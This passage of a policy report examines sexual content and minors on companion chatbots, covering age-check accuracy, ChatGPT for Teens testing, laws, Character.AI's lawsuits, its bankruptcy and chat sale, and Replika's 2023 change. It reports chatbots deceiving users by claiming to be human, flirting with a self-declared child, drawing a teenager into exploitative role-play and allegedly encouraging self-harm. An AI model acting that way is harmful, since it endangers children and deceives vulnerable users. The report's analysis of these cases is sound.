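| Payment card | Card details | The child has a card or uses a parent's | Those without a card |
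| Age prediction | A record of account activity | The child's habits look like an adult's | Those whose habits look like a teenager's |
| Facial age estimation | A selfie | The child looks older | Those who look young |
| Identity document | A document, usually with a selfie | The document is forged or borrowed | Those without a document |

Asking for a birth date costs almost nothing and collects little data, but eSafety considers it "flawed and inadequate" as the only check. An app-store age rating doesn't block children unless the store enforces it. In mid-2025, Apple's store checked ages only where someone had turned on parental controls. Apple announced stricter checks for adult-rated apps in Australia in February 2026, but an app store can't check people who open a chatbot in a web browser.

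eSafety's survey gives some idea of how often these weak checks fail. Two percent of Australian children aged 10 to 17 had used a companion app meant for adults. That is roughly a quarter of the children who had used any companion.

Requiring payment is a slightly stronger barrier. Chai told eSafety that it stopped offering free access in Australia in March 2026, so people there need a subscription to chat. But payment doesn't prove a user's age, because a teenager may have a debit card or use a parent's, though the charge might alert the parent to the app.

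Checking identity documents is the most accurate method because they state a date of birth. The company or a contractor usually compares the photograph on the document with a new selfie to confirm that it belongs to the user. This method also collects the most personal information, including a name and often an address.

### How well can software judge a face?

Facial age estimation software learns from photographs of people whose ages are known. It estimates how old a person looks without needing to identify them. The estimates are often wrong by several years, so a service for adults may set its threshold well above 18. Under a rule called Challenge 25, the service admits anyone who appears to be 25 or older and asks everyone else for another proof of age.

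The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) tests these programs on millions of official photographs. The August 2025 update of *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation* (Hanaoka, Ngan and colleagues, 2024) reports results for 33 programs. The table shows how four of them would perform under Challenge 25, based on tests with photographs from immigration offices.

| Program | 14-year-olds passed | 16-year-olds passed | 17-year-olds passed | Adults aged 18 to 71 sent to a second check |
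|---|---|---|---|---|
| Idemia 002 | 0.1% | 0.8% | 1.9% | 14.0% |
| Cognitec 000 | 0.3% | 1.6% | 2.7% | 13.9% |
| Dermalog 001 | 3.9% | 9.7% | 13.4% | 12.2% |
| AIlu 001 | 24.6% | 44.4% | 52.2% | 4.8% |

AIlu's program stops the fewest adults and passes so many children because it tends to guess ages too high. Idemia's 14 percent comes mostly from the rule. The calculation gives every age from 18 to 71 equal weight, and ages 18 to 24 make up 13 percent of that range, so even a perfect program would send 13 percent of adults to a second check.

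On a service popular with young adults, a much larger share of users would need another way to prove their age. Idemia's program passed only 10 percent of 20-year-olds. Raising the pass mark to age 28 would cut the share of 17-year-olds it admits from 1.9 to 0.7 percent, but even more young adults would need a second check.

NIST has since tested newer programs. Biometric Update's *NIST biometric age estimation update show demographic, accuracy gains* reports that Dermalog's program had the lowest Challenge 25 error rate in May 2026, at 1.7 percent, plus or minus 1 percentage point.

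Error rates vary widely between groups. Innovatrics 001 passed about 5 percent of 17-year-olds overall, but 17 percent of 17-year-old girls born in East Africa and 2 percent of those born in Eastern Europe. Most of the programs had higher error rates for girls than for boys.

Accuracy also depends on the quality of the photograph and the estimated age required to pass. Britain plans to test Cognitec's facial estimation software on asylum seekers whose age is in dispute. Lighthouse Reports, a group of investigative journalists, examined the system with WIRED and The Independent and found that it classed more than two-thirds of 16-year-olds as adults on poor-quality border photographs, according to ID Tech Wire (2026). An earlier Cognitec program passed only 1.6 percent of 16-year-olds in the table, but it was tested on clearer photographs and required an estimated age of 25 instead of 18.

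People also find it difficult to judge age. POST, the British Parliament's research office, reports that 17 percent of asylum seekers whom officials initially judged to be adults in the second half of 2025 turned out to be children.

Yoti, a company that sells age checks, argued in 2024 that its software does better in real use than in NIST's tests because it was trained mainly on phone selfies, which NIST doesn't use. That is plausible, since photo quality affects accuracy so much, but Yoti is citing its own tests. NIST also didn't test people who used make-up or disguises to look older, as a teenager might.

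### What OpenAI's errors mean at its scale

Age prediction can start without a selfie or a document. OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026) lists the signals its software uses, including how long the account has existed, when the user is active, usage patterns over time and the age the user gave. The software also uses the general topics of conversation, according to *ChatGPT for Teens*, a test report from the Youth AI Safety Institute, a division of Common Sense Media. OpenAI says it applies the safer settings when it is unsure of a user's age. Adults whom the software mistakes for minors can confirm their age with a selfie through Persona, an identity-checking company.

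The Wall Street Journal reported the 12 percent error rate. Engadget summarises that report, along with an estimate that about 100 million teenagers use ChatGPT each week. If the software mistook 12 percent of them for adults, it would misclassify about 12 million teenagers.

That is probably more than the number of teenagers who don't get the protections, because those who give their real age get the teenage settings whatever the software predicts. But the error rate could be higher than 12 percent among minors who claim to be adults, because the software uses their false age as one of its signals.

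OpenAI could catch more minors with a stricter setting, but that would also wrongly flag more adults. As a hypothetical example, if ChatGPT had 700 million adult users and the stricter setting wrongly flagged 5 percent of them, 35 million adults would have to prove their age or accept the teenage version.

Suppose also that the stricter setting halves the number of missed minors to 6 million. The software would then flag 94 million minors and 35 million adults, so about 73 percent of its flags would be right. The share would be much lower for a content filter with similar error rates, because forbidden messages are rare, while one in eight users in this example is a minor. But the stricter setting would still make up to six more adults prove their age for each additional minor caught.

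Whether that trade-off is worthwhile depends on what the adult version contains. OpenAI's plan to allow erotica for adults is on hold, so a teenager who gets the adult settings gains less access to sexual material than the plan would have allowed. Failing to identify a minor would matter more if OpenAI revived the plan.

The Youth AI Safety Institute wants OpenAI to treat all users as minors until it has verified that they are adults. In the example, all 700 million adults would have to prove their age to use the adult version. Minors would no longer get through because software misjudged their age, but far more people would have to hand over a selfie or document.

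### How practice changed after mid-2025

None of the four companion companies that eSafety questioned had robust age checks between July and September 2025. Character.AI, Chub AI and Nomi said they permanently banned or suspended users they found to be under the minimum age, while Chai took no action. Character.AI had a separate version for teenagers, with stricter filters and fewer characters, but a teenager could avoid that version by claiming to be an adult, because there was no robust check.

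On 29 October 2025, Character.AI announced that it would end open-ended chat for under-18s by 25 November. Nolan (2025), in *Character.AI bans teens from talking to its chatbots amid mounting lawsuits*, reports that the company first limited teenagers to two hours of chat a day and planned to reduce the limit over the following weeks. Teenagers would still be able to make videos and stories with the characters. The company also introduced a system to sort users into age brackets.

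Character.AI attributed the change partly to questions from regulators, and several families were suing it. That month, the Bureau of Investigative Journalism had reported that a character based on the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein continued to flirt with an adult reporter after she said she was a child. A ban on chat protects children even from characters that would ignore their age, but only if the company knows which users are children.

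Meetali Jain, a lawyer for several of the families, called the ban a "good first step" but said the company had not explained how it would verify ages or protect privacy. She also worried about teenagers who would suddenly lose a character they had come to depend on emotionally. According to eSafety, the ban and the new age checks came to Australia in early 2026.

Other companion companies made smaller changes. Nomi told eSafety that it had improved its age checks or planned to improve them, and Chub AI withdrew from Australia.

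OpenAI instead kept teenagers on ChatGPT but gave them a more restricted version. In *Building towards age prediction* (September 2025), the company said it would put teenagers' safety ahead of privacy and freedom when these conflicted. It began introducing age prediction on 20 January 2026, and ChatGPT for Teens followed on 18 August.

Users get ChatGPT for Teens automatically if they give an age from 13 to 17 or if OpenAI's software estimates that they are under 18 (OpenAI, *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens*, 2026). According to The Next Web's *OpenAI launches ChatGPT for Teens and will auto-enrol under-18s*, teenagers don't have to open a new account. The product is the same app with added settings, instructions and classifiers. OpenAI estimates users' ages but does not verify them (Fortune, 2026).

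Some larger platforms combine several methods. PPC Land, a marketing news site, reports that Google uses software to identify likely minors and lets people correct a mistake with a selfie or an identity document. In May 2026, Meta began estimating age from visual signs such as height and bone structure on Instagram in the EU and Brazil, and on Facebook in the United States.

### Common Sense Media's test of ChatGPT for Teens

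On 7 October 2026, the Youth AI Safety Institute rated ChatGPT an "unacceptable risk" for under-18s and urged OpenAI to keep them from using it. The rating was mainly due to how ChatGPT handled mental health crises, and it did much better on sexual content.

The researchers had already tested ChatGPT in July and early August, using accounts run by adults who gave ages from 13 to 17. After the launch, they repeated the same prompts on similar accounts, for a total of more than 4,000. ChatGPT refused every request for romantic or sexual role-play before and after the launch. It also gave generally suitable advice about puberty and coming out.

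ChatGPT had already refused all of these requests, so the new version didn't improve the refusals. The testers did find a gap in its rules on romance. If a tester spoke as though they and ChatGPT were already a couple, for instance by accusing it of cheating, it sometimes answered as the partner. The replies described were not sexual, but they seem to contradict the institute's statement that ChatGPT refused every request for romantic role-play.

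The test did not cover images, voice or group chats, and all the accounts were in the San Francisco area. OpenAI may have changed the underlying model between the two rounds, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the teenage version. The second round ended on 28 September, before OpenAI released GPT-6 Luna. That model's under-18 score for sexual content was reportedly lower, so the good result may not apply to it.

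A separate test examined whether OpenAI would notice a child who had lied about their age. Researchers opened several accounts with a stated age of 19 and sent about 1,000 prompts in more than 160 chats over seven days. They talked about middle-school homework, puberty and needing their parents to drive them places, and some said they were 13. ChatGPT acknowledged this in its replies but never switched an account to the teenage version.

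Fried (2026) reports in *Not safe for kids* that OpenAI disputed the institute's methods and said the tests did not reflect how its safeguards work in practice. The company said it deliberately relies on several signals rather than one statement about age, and may need up to two weeks to decide. In the meantime, it adds some protections, but they are weaker than those in ChatGPT for Teens.

OpenAI has a reasonable case for not switching an account because of one sentence. An adult might be writing dialogue for a story, or a parent might have handed a child the phone. A seven-day test also can't show what would have happened by the end of the second week, and the software may have detected signs that the testers were adults.

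But two weeks is a long time for a 13-year-old to go without the full protections, especially after telling the chatbot their age several times. OpenAI could apply the teenage settings straight away and remove them if other signals pointed to an adult. The institute also saw no sign of the interim protections. However, it describes no attempts at sexual role-play on these accounts, so it is unclear what ChatGPT would have refused.

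The Youth AI Safety Institute warns that parents who see ChatGPT refer to a child's age may assume the teenage protections are on. Common Sense Media's Robbie Torney similarly told Dupré that parents would not be able to tell how little the new version had changed. The institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* discloses that the institute gets some of its funding from companies whose products it evaluates. The institute says it has full editorial independence, and it let OpenAI check a draft for factual errors.

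### What age checks cost everyone else

A company that checks identity documents could link a person's legal name to their sexual conversations. If a companion service kept those documents, a breach like Muah.ai's could reveal who made each sexual request, and blackmailers would easily find those users.

*AI Chatbots' Coming Age-Verification Headache* (NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, 2025) argues that this risk is greater at small companies. OpenAI says it deletes verification data as soon as a check is complete, and public attention gives it a reason to keep that promise. Smaller companies attract less scrutiny and may be tempted to use the data for advertising. Character.AI's privacy terms, for instance, allowed it to share user data with advertising partners.

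Facial estimation can reveal much less about a user. Hanaoka and colleagues note that the software doesn't need to keep the photograph or any data derived from it. One supplier told Biometric Update that its program can run entirely in the user's browser, so the picture never leaves the device. Critics still object to scanning faces on a large scale. The encyclopedia article *Facial age estimation* quotes a joint statement in which twenty digital rights groups call the practice "systematic and invasive processing of young people's data".

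Age prediction also intrudes on privacy, although most users don't have to provide anything. The software has to analyse the behaviour of adults as well as children, and OpenAI's version does this partly by analysing what they talk about. People who would never upload a passport may object just as much to a company studying their conversations to estimate their age.

A check that reveals only whether someone is over 18 would solve much of the problem with documents. A bank, government office or specialist company first confirms the person's age and puts a digitally signed proof on their phone. When a chatbot service requests proof of age, the phone sends this proof, which shows that the person is over 18 but doesn't include their name or date of birth. The service checks the signature to confirm that the proof is genuine.

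The issuer of a proof of age still has to see evidence of the person's age once. A badly designed system could also let the issuer see which services the person visits, so the proof should work without contacting the issuer each time. A parent could still lend a child an unlocked phone. But a breach at the chatbot company would not expose identity documents, because the company would never have received them.

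This doesn't help adults who have no accepted document and no bank account. They may be poor, recently arrived in a country or waiting for a replacement passport. Facial estimation gives many of them another option, but it works worst for adults in their early twenties, who often fail a Challenge 25 check because they look their age. Companies can reduce the harm by accepting several kinds of proof. An adult who can't prove their age to ChatGPT can still use the teenage version, but a service that bans under-18s may shut them out completely.

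If a parent and child share a device and use one account, a document check that confirms the parent's age also lets the child in. Age prediction might detect the child, but could then restrict the parent as well. Separate profiles would help if families used them, and a service could ask for another quick check before allowing sexual content.

Teenagers may also lose access to useful information about puberty and sexual health, which about a quarter of the young chatbot users in Thorn's survey had looked for. Some may have nobody else they feel able to ask, and a teenager worried about a parent's reaction to their sexuality may be unwilling to link their account to that parent's. Companies can avoid much of this loss by restricting sexual role-play but not sex education. The institute's results suggest that ChatGPT largely managed this, since it refused the role-play but still answered questions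 about puberty.

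## What does the law require?

The law is much stricter about sexual images than about sexual text, and companion chatbots mostly produce text. Realistic AI-generated images of child sexual abuse are illegal in Australia, Britain, Canada and the United States. A written scene with the same content can lead to prison in Australia, but someone in England who keeps it private may commit no offence. Laws written for companion chatbots are newer, and many deal more with suicide than with sex.

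### Sexual images of real people

In the United States, the Take It Down Act of 2025 made it a crime to knowingly publish a sexual image of an identifiable person without consent, whether it is a photograph or a deepfake. Since May 2026, platforms that host users' posts have had 48 hours to remove such an image after a valid request. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, enforces the deadline. The Act does not cover someone who makes such an image with a chatbot and shows it to nobody.

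Since February 2026, it has been an offence in England and Wales to create an intimate image of an adult without consent, or to ask for one to be created, even if nobody publishes it.

These offences mainly affect individual users. Since December 2026, the European Union has also banned undressing software itself. Britain's government announced a similar ban a year earlier. A ban is easy to apply to an app sold for undressing people, but with a general image editor such as Grok's, a regulator has to decide how much a company must do to prevent misuse.

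None of these laws covers a text role-play about a real colleague. Stalking law may apply if the user harasses her with it, as it did to the Massachusetts man whose chatbots posed as a professor. Even if the user keeps the role-play private, privacy law may restrict what the company does with her details.

### When is a written scene a crime?

Whether it is a crime to write a text-only sexual scene about an invented child with a chatbot depends heavily on the country.

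| Country | Sexual writing about an invented child | If the user keeps it private |
|---|---|---|
| Australia | Illegal if reasonable people would find it offensive | Still illegal |
| Canada | Illegal if such sexual activity is its main feature and its purpose is sexual | Legal if the user created it alone |
| England and Wales | Publishing it can be illegal if it is obscene | Usually legal |
| United States | Distributing it can be illegal if it is obscene | Possession at home is protected |

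Australia's federal Criminal Code defines child abuse material to include descriptions of a person who is "implied to be" under 18, so the child doesn't have to be real. Canada's Criminal Code also covers writing, but in *R v Sharpe* (2001) the Supreme Court made an exception for work that people create alone and keep for their own use. A chatbot user may not qualify for this exception, because the company's model writes part of the scene and the company may store it.

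In England and Wales, the offences of possessing child abuse material cover images but not stories. Prosecutors can use the Obscene Publications Act 1959 against text that tends to "deprave and corrupt" its likely readers, but only if someone publishes it. The Court of Appeal held in 2012 that sending text to one person in a private online chat could count as publication, but when a user writes to a chatbot, there may be no human reader. A separate law bans possessing instructions for sexually abusing children, which might cover the grooming guidance that the IWF says some chatbot services provide.

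American child pornography law covers only visual material. Text can still be obscene if it is patently offensive, appeals to a prurient interest in sex and has no serious value. Prosecutions over text alone are rare, but in 2022 a federal appeals court upheld most of the convictions of a man who ran a website of stories about child sexual abuse. The Supreme Court has protected the possession of obscene material at home since *Stanley v. Georgia* (1969), but federal law prohibits receiving it over the internet.

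These differences come mainly from disagreement about what the law is meant to prevent. The US Supreme Court allowed a special ban on child abuse images because making them harms a real child. In *Ashcroft v. Free Speech Coalition* (2002), it struck down a ban on virtual images that involved no real child, finding only a remote connection between such images and later abuse. Canada's Supreme Court required less proof in *Sharpe*, accepting that Parliament could act on a reasonable fear that the material encourages abuse or helps abusers groom children.

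Neither court had evidence about chatbots, and there is still almost none. A country that requires proof of harm will therefore tend to allow private role-play, while one that requires only a reasonable fear of harm can ban it. Better research could more easily change the law in the United States than in Australia, where the offence does not depend on proof that the text leads to abuse.

The law is usually more lenient about fictional adults. In England and Wales, it is illegal to possess a realistic pornographic image of rape, but not a written rape scene. McGlynn and colleagues count role-played rape as violence, so they see the omission of text as a gap in the law.

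### Who has to check a user's age?

Several governments have focused on keeping children away from sexual chatbots rather than banning what the chatbots write. The rules and proposals differ on whether a company must find out a user's age or only respond once it knows.

| Place | Rule about age | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Australia | Companion services that can produce sexual material must use age assurance | In force since 9 March 2026 |
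| Britain | Services with pornographic images or video must use strong age checks | In force since 2025 |
| California | Extra duties apply when an operator knows a user is a minor | In force since January 2026 |
| New York | Companies could not offer companion chatbots to under-18s | Passed by the legislature in June 2026 |
| US, KIDS Act | Platforms with sexually explicit material would have to verify ages | Passed by the House in June 2026 |
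| US, GUARD Act | Companion services would have to verify ages and exclude minors | Introduced, as of August 2026 |

Australia's rules have the largest stated penalty for a single breach, up to A$49.5 million. The rules are in industry codes that eSafety registered. These codes also restrict children's access to material such as encouragement of self-harm.

Britain's Online Safety Act allows fines of up to £18 million or 10 percent of a company's worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. Its age-check rules for pornography cover services with explicit pictures but exempt those that offer only written erotica. The Act was written mainly for search engines and services where users share content, so it can cover a site where people publish characters but miss a companion that talks to each user alone.

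In February 2026, the British government announced that it would bring all chatbots under the Act's duties on illegal content. The change would help with material that is already criminal, but most written erotica is legal. In England, an adult who sends sexual messages to a child under 16 for sexual gratification commits a crime, but the offence applies only to people, not to a chatbot that sends the same messages.

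Italy used privacy law to act against Replika before it had any law about chatbots. In February 2023, its data protection authority ordered Replika to stop processing Italian users' data, partly because of the risk to children. In 2025, the authority fined Luka, the company that makes Replika, €5 million. It found that Luka had lacked a valid legal basis for using people's data and had no age checks, although Luka said the service was not for minors. The case did not establish what a companion chatbot may say to an adult.

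In the United States, bans on AI companions for children are spreading faster than evidence about them. Tech Times' *New York Bans AI Companion Chatbots for Kids* (2026) reports that New York's bill would let the state's attorney general seek up to $25,000 per violation. Lawmakers had passed the bill, but it still needed the governor's signature.

Congress has moved more slowly. The House approved its children's online safety package by a wide margin on 29 June, according to PYMNTS's *House Passes Bipartisan Children’s Online Safety Package, but Senate Divide Clouds Prospects* (2026). A Senate committee has since advanced four proposals of its own, and some senators have called the House package "toothless", as Law360's *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel* reports.

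### The case against age mandates and bans

American laws of this kind will probably face free-speech challenges. In *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton* (2025), the Supreme Court upheld a Texas law that requires age checks on websites where more than a third of the material is sexual and harmful to minors. An app that sells erotic role-play might meet that threshold, but a general assistant would not.

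A complete ban on companion chatbots for children is harder to defend, because it would also stop innocent conversations. In *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011), the Supreme Court struck down California's ban on selling violent video games to minors. It was not persuaded by studies linking the games to aggression, or by the argument that interactive games deserve less protection than books. States may be able to distinguish chatbots from video games, since no author chooses each reply, but they would still need better evidence than they have now.

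*AI Chatbots* (2026), a report by the Virginia legislature's Joint Commission on Technology and Science (JCOTS), notes another argument opponents could use. The First Amendment protects the right to receive speech as well as to speak, so users might have a claim even if chatbots have no speech rights. As of August, it was too early to know whether anyone would sue on this basis.

In *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn't) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, Ambrose (2026) argues on practical grounds against age checks for every user, content restrictions and bans for all minors. She wrote it for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank that technology companies help to fund. She argues that lawmakers are copying failed social media policies, which cut children off from useful tools and inconvenience adults, and that a different law in every state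 would be hard for companies to follow.

Ambrose proposes an optional "child flag" that parents could set once on a device. Apps and websites with age-restricted content would have to check for the flag and block the child. Nobody would need to upload a passport, and the chatbot company would collect no extra personal data.

The proposal would spare adults most of the drawbacks of age checks, but it relies on parents knowing there is something to block, and many don't know their child has used a companion chatbot. A child could also use an old phone without a flag. A 2025 California law addresses part of this problem by requiring operating systems to ask for a user's age during setup and pass an age bracket to apps. Parents can enter a child's age without knowing about chatbots, though they may still enter it incorrectly.

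### Duties to design safely and report problems

California's SB 243, passed in 2025, was the first state law to deal with sexual content from companion chatbots. If an operator knows that a user is a minor, it must remind the user every three hours that the chatbot isn't human and that they should take a break. It must also take reasonable measures to stop the chatbot from producing sexually explicit images or telling the minor to engage in sexual conduct. The statute refers to "visual material", so a company could argue that an explicit written story is allowed, although JCOTS describes this provision as a ban on sexually explicit material in general.

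New York's existing companion law, also from 2025, requires operators to make reasonable efforts to detect and respond to signs of suicide or self-harm. They must also regularly remind users that they are talking to a machine. The law has no rule about sexual content.

In the first seven months of 2026, state legislatures considered about 100 chatbot bills, and governors signed 16, ten of which had specific provisions for minors. The White House had discouraged states from passing burdensome AI laws in December 2025, but it made an exception for child safety. JCOTS thinks this exception led several states to focus on minors.

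Much of the argument over these laws is about their exemptions. Many advocacy groups withdrew their support for SB 243 after industry representatives obtained changes, including exemptions for smart speakers and video games. *Google is helping write AI chatbot safety laws* (McQue, 2026), an investigation for NPR, reports that technology companies are trying to get some of their key products exempted from state bills.

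Some exemptions are sensible, such as one for a bank's customer-service chatbot, which doesn't need to remind people to take breaks. SB 243 also limits its exemption for video games to characters that cannot discuss sexually explicit conduct, mental health or self-harm. An exemption based on a product's name or stated purpose is more worrying, since many people use general assistants as companions. JCOTS recommends covering all chatbots and exempting only those that have demonstrated safeguards or lack risky features, such as memory that lasts between conversations.

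It also suggests making sexual and romantic conversation an option that adults have to turn on. This would help people who never wanted a sexual chatbot and keep the choice for adults who did. An operator that ignored a user's settings, as some Replika reviewers described, would also be easier to hold responsible.

The European Union's AI Act imposes broader duties. Since February 2025, it has banned AI systems that cause significant harm by manipulating people or exploiting weaknesses due to age. The ban might cover a companion that pressures a lonely teenager into a sexual relationship, but a regulator would have to show that the system distorted the teenager's behaviour and was likely to cause significant harm. Since August 2026, the Act has also required that people be told when they are dealing with an AI. That rule would be easier to apply to the characters that told ParentsTogether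 Action's testers they were human.

Some regulators can also require companies to answer questions about safety. Australia's eSafety regulator used this power to learn that some companion services had no safety staff. In September 2025, the FTC ordered Alphabet, Character.AI, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI to explain how they test companions and limit harm to children. The inquiry is a study, not an allegation that any of them broke the law.

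American companies must report apparent child sexual abuse material to NCMEC once they know about it, but federal law doesn't require them to look for it. A company that never checks its users' pictures may therefore have less to report than one that checks them. State chatbot laws could require more checking, but JCOTS points out that attorneys general often lack the staff to enforce such laws.

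### An offence of dangerous deployment

McGlynn and colleagues want Britain to make the dangerous deployment of a chatbot a criminal offence. This would hold those who release an unsafe product responsible, whereas most existing offences focus on what a user does with it. The closest familiar comparison is dangerous driving, which can be a crime even if the driver didn't mean to hurt anyone.

Such an offence could deal with unwanted sexual advances and abusive role-play, where there may be no guilty user. It might also get more attention from executives than a fine their company can afford.

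Deciding what counts as dangerous is difficult because every large chatbot will sometimes produce something harmful. If one bad reply were enough for a conviction, no company could safely offer a chatbot. The offence would be fairer if prosecutors had to prove that a company knew of a serious risk and failed to take reasonable steps. Chub AI's menu of abuse categories would be strong evidence under that test, but a single unexpected reply from a carefully tested model would not.

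### What families and states have alleged in court

People who say a chatbot harmed them can also sue. The best-known case began in 2024, when Megan Garcia sued Character.AI after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, killed himself. According to *Character.AI’s December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids’ Data* (Jones, 2026), her complaint alleged that a chatbot drew him into a sexually exploitative relationship and reinforced his suicidal thoughts.

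Character.AI argued that the First Amendment protected its chatbots' words. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida declined to accept that argument at an early stage of the case and allowed Garcia to pursue claims that the app was a defective product. The ruling matters to other families because a product claim can focus on how a company designed its chatbot, and the family doesn't have to prove that anyone at the company intended the harm.

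Character.AI and Google settled with Garcia in January 2026, before a jury heard the evidence, and the court dismissed the case in October. Harrison Dupré (2026) reports in *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data* that Character.AI also settled several other families' suits in 2026. The settlements leave open whether a chatbot's output is protected speech and how a family can prove that a chatbot caused a death.

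Kentucky sued Character.AI the same month. The state's attorney general, Russell Coleman, alleges that the company designed its products to keep children engaged at the expense of their well-being. According to Jones, Kentucky also alleges that Character.AI did not get parents' consent for children under 13 and used minors' personal disclosures to improve its model.

Coleman released an unredacted complaint on 7 October. It quotes chatbots that allegedly encouraged users to starve or cut themselves, according to the Reuters report *Character.AI chatbots encouraged users to cut and starve themselves, Kentucky alleges* (Horwitz, 2026). The examples in the report concern self-harm, not sex, and it is unclear how the chats came about. Character.AI did not immediately respond to Reuters, but has said that it prioritises users' safety. Google, which licensed Character.AI's technology and rehired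 its founders in 2024, said it played no part in developing the products.

European users may soon find it easier to sue under the EU's revised product liability rules, which cover AI systems. The rules apply only to products that go on the market after 9 December 2026, so they will not help people harmed by older versions of a companion, including most of the Replika users in the Drexel study.

### Why Character.AI went bankrupt

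Character.AI filed for Chapter 11 bankruptcy on 12 October 2026, which allows it to keep operating while a court supervises the sale of its assets. In its announcement, *An Update on Character.ai* (2026), the company blamed "significant legal, regulatory, and operational headwinds". KQED's *Your Chatbot Just Went Bankrupt. What Happens Now to Your User Data?* reports that the company's chief executive, Colin Adams, cited high legal costs, difficulty becoming profitable and potential investors' worries about litigation in a sworn statement. He also told the court that 46 states and territories were investigating the company.

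Character.AI was losing $8 million to $9 million a month, according to The News International. It had about 12 million monthly users, so its product was popular but didn't make enough money. Ending chat for under-18s may have reduced its revenue, but Adams's reported reasons don't show by how much. Legal costs are different from the cost of following safety rules. Earlier protections might have prevented some legal costs, because some of the suits concerned events from before the company adopted its strictest protections.

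A company's bankruptcy can hurt people who have claims against it. States can usually continue to enforce their laws against a bankrupt company, but collecting money from it is harder. A buyer of the company's assets often takes them free of earlier claims. If that happens here, the platform could continue under a new owner while people it allegedly harmed share whatever is left of the old company.

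### Who gets the chats?

Character.AI put users' private conversations up for sale, including those from 2.1 million US accounts registered to minors. *Character.AI will auction chats from 2.1 million minors' accounts Tuesday* (Hong, 2026) reports that the records also include IP addresses and risk scores that Character.AI gave to users it had flagged. Some of the conversations are sexually explicit ones that characters drew children and adults into, according to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Challenges Plan to Auction Off Character.AI Users’ Private Chats* (2026).

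American bankruptcy law gives personal data some protection. If a company promised customers not to transfer their data, the court can approve a sale that breaks this promise only after considering the privacy consequences and other laws. An independent privacy ombudsman advises the judge.

Character.AI's promises are therefore central to the dispute. Its privacy policy stated that it did not sell personal information "for monetary consideration". But according to *DOJ raises privacy concerns over potential sale of Character.AI chats* (Smalley, 2026), the Justice Department's bankruptcy office called the policy "ambiguous" and thought it might permit the sale of at least some chats. The office also quoted a Character.AI chatbot promising a user that it would share nothing without permission, and asked for an ombudsman, who was appointed on 18 November.

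The first bidder for the platform increased the suspicion. Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC was formed on 13 November, and Character.AI chose the LLC's $10 million offer as the opening bid the next day. Character.AI tried to keep the bidder's backer secret, but Judge Brendan Shannon required it to name the backer before the auction. The backer was Octave Advisors, a New York investment firm.

Attorneys general from 41 states and the District of Columbia objected to the proposed terms in late November. They said the buyer would not have to follow Character.AI's privacy policies or honour requests to delete data, and could resell the chats. They asked the court to exclude children's chats and other sensitive data from any sale.

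Smirks and Pangs won the auction with a bid of more than $32 million, including $24.7 million in cash. Disney separately won a $20 million licence to some of Character.AI's technology, but the licence does not include the app or users' chats.

The company answered part of the states' objection in *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2 December 2026). It said that the buyer would not receive any under-18 accounts or their data. It also denied that it was selling to a data buyer, and said that adults' chats would move with the platform so that adults could keep using it.

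Excluding under-18 accounts may still leave many children's chats in the sale. Some children gave a false age when they signed up, and Character.AI may never have identified them. Other users have turned 18 since they wrote their chats. The states objected to selling chats that people "created when they were minors", which would cover both groups. Character.AI could use recorded birth dates to identify users who have since turned 18, but finding children who gave a false age would require the unreliable methods that companies use to estimate age.

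Removing chats also doesn't remove what a model has learned from them. Jones argues that the court should pause the sale of the data and models until it knows how Character.AI built them. The FTC has ordered companies to destroy models trained on improperly obtained data, including a weight-loss service that had collected information from children under 13. A similar order here could greatly reduce the platform's value, and so the money available to creditors. Character.AI told its proposed buyer that it had records of the source of each model's transferred training data, so the court could at least check which models used children's chats.

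Shannon is due to consider the sale on 7 and 8 December. If he approves it, Character.AI expects to complete the deal around 31 December. If the deal with Smirks and Pangs then fails, another bidder, Immersive Holdings, can buy the platform.

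## Do restrictions reduce harm or move it elsewhere?

Restrictions on sexual content probably reduce some harm and move some elsewhere. When age-check laws led Pornhub to block users in many American states, adults there spent about a tenth less time on pornography sites overall. Most of the blocked viewing continued by other means. Nobody has published a comparable measurement for companion chatbots.

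The displacement argument is that if large services refuse sexual content, people will get it from smaller services with fewer safeguards, or from open-weight models with no outside filters. The R Street Institute, a think tank, makes a general version of this argument in *Online safety laws could backfire in major ways*, warning that restrictions may lead to more dangerous behaviour. "You don't eliminate demand," Cristina López G, who co-wrote Graphika's report on harmful characters, said in The Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *Meet the developers cashing in on AI intimacy* (2026).

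### How much displacement would cancel the benefit?

If a restriction makes one service harmless but some of its users take their sexual chats elsewhere, the effect on total harm depends on how much use moves and how harmful the new service is.

| Share of the use that moves | Total harm rises if an hour elsewhere is more than |
|---|---|
| 10% | 10 times as harmful as before |
| 25% | 4 times as harmful |
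| 50% | Twice as harmful |
| 80% | 1.25 times as harmful |

At these values, total harm stays the same, and below them it falls. This calculation leaves out any distress the restriction itself causes. It also has to be done separately for each kind of harm, because people differ in how badly they want the content. People looking for sexualised child characters have a strong reason to switch apps, but people who never wanted sexual messages have none, so displacement is hardly an objection to stopping unwanted advances.

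### Replika's change in 2023

The closest thing to a natural experiment on a companion chatbot began on 3 February 2023, when Italy's data protection authority acted against Replika. The company then removed erotic role-play for users worldwide, and companions that had taken part in sexual conversations now replied "let's change the subject". On 24 March, Replika let people who had joined before 1 February switch back to the old version. Newer users could not, and the company planned a separate romance app, as Anna Tong reported for Reuters.

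*Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI* (De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues, 2024) analysed 12,793 posts from Replika forums on Reddit in January and February 2023. After the update, negative posts rose from about 23 a day to 141, and from a quarter of all posts to more than a third. The researchers found no similar rise in the same weeks of 2022 or after another Replika update. They also read 100 posts that their software had classed as sad. Sixty linked the sadness to changes in the companion, and 40 described losing it completely.

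The share of posts with language suggesting mental health problems rose fivefold, from 0.13 percent (four posts) to 0.65 percent (63 posts). These counts are small, and people in crisis may be more likely to post than people who were less upset, so the figures don't measure how common serious distress was among Replika's users.

It is also unclear how much of the distress was about sex. Free users, who had never had erotic role-play, also complained that their companions' personalities had changed. Fabes recounts that Replika's chief executive later acknowledged that the personality "was gone". A companion that politely declined sex but otherwise behaved as before might have upset fewer people.

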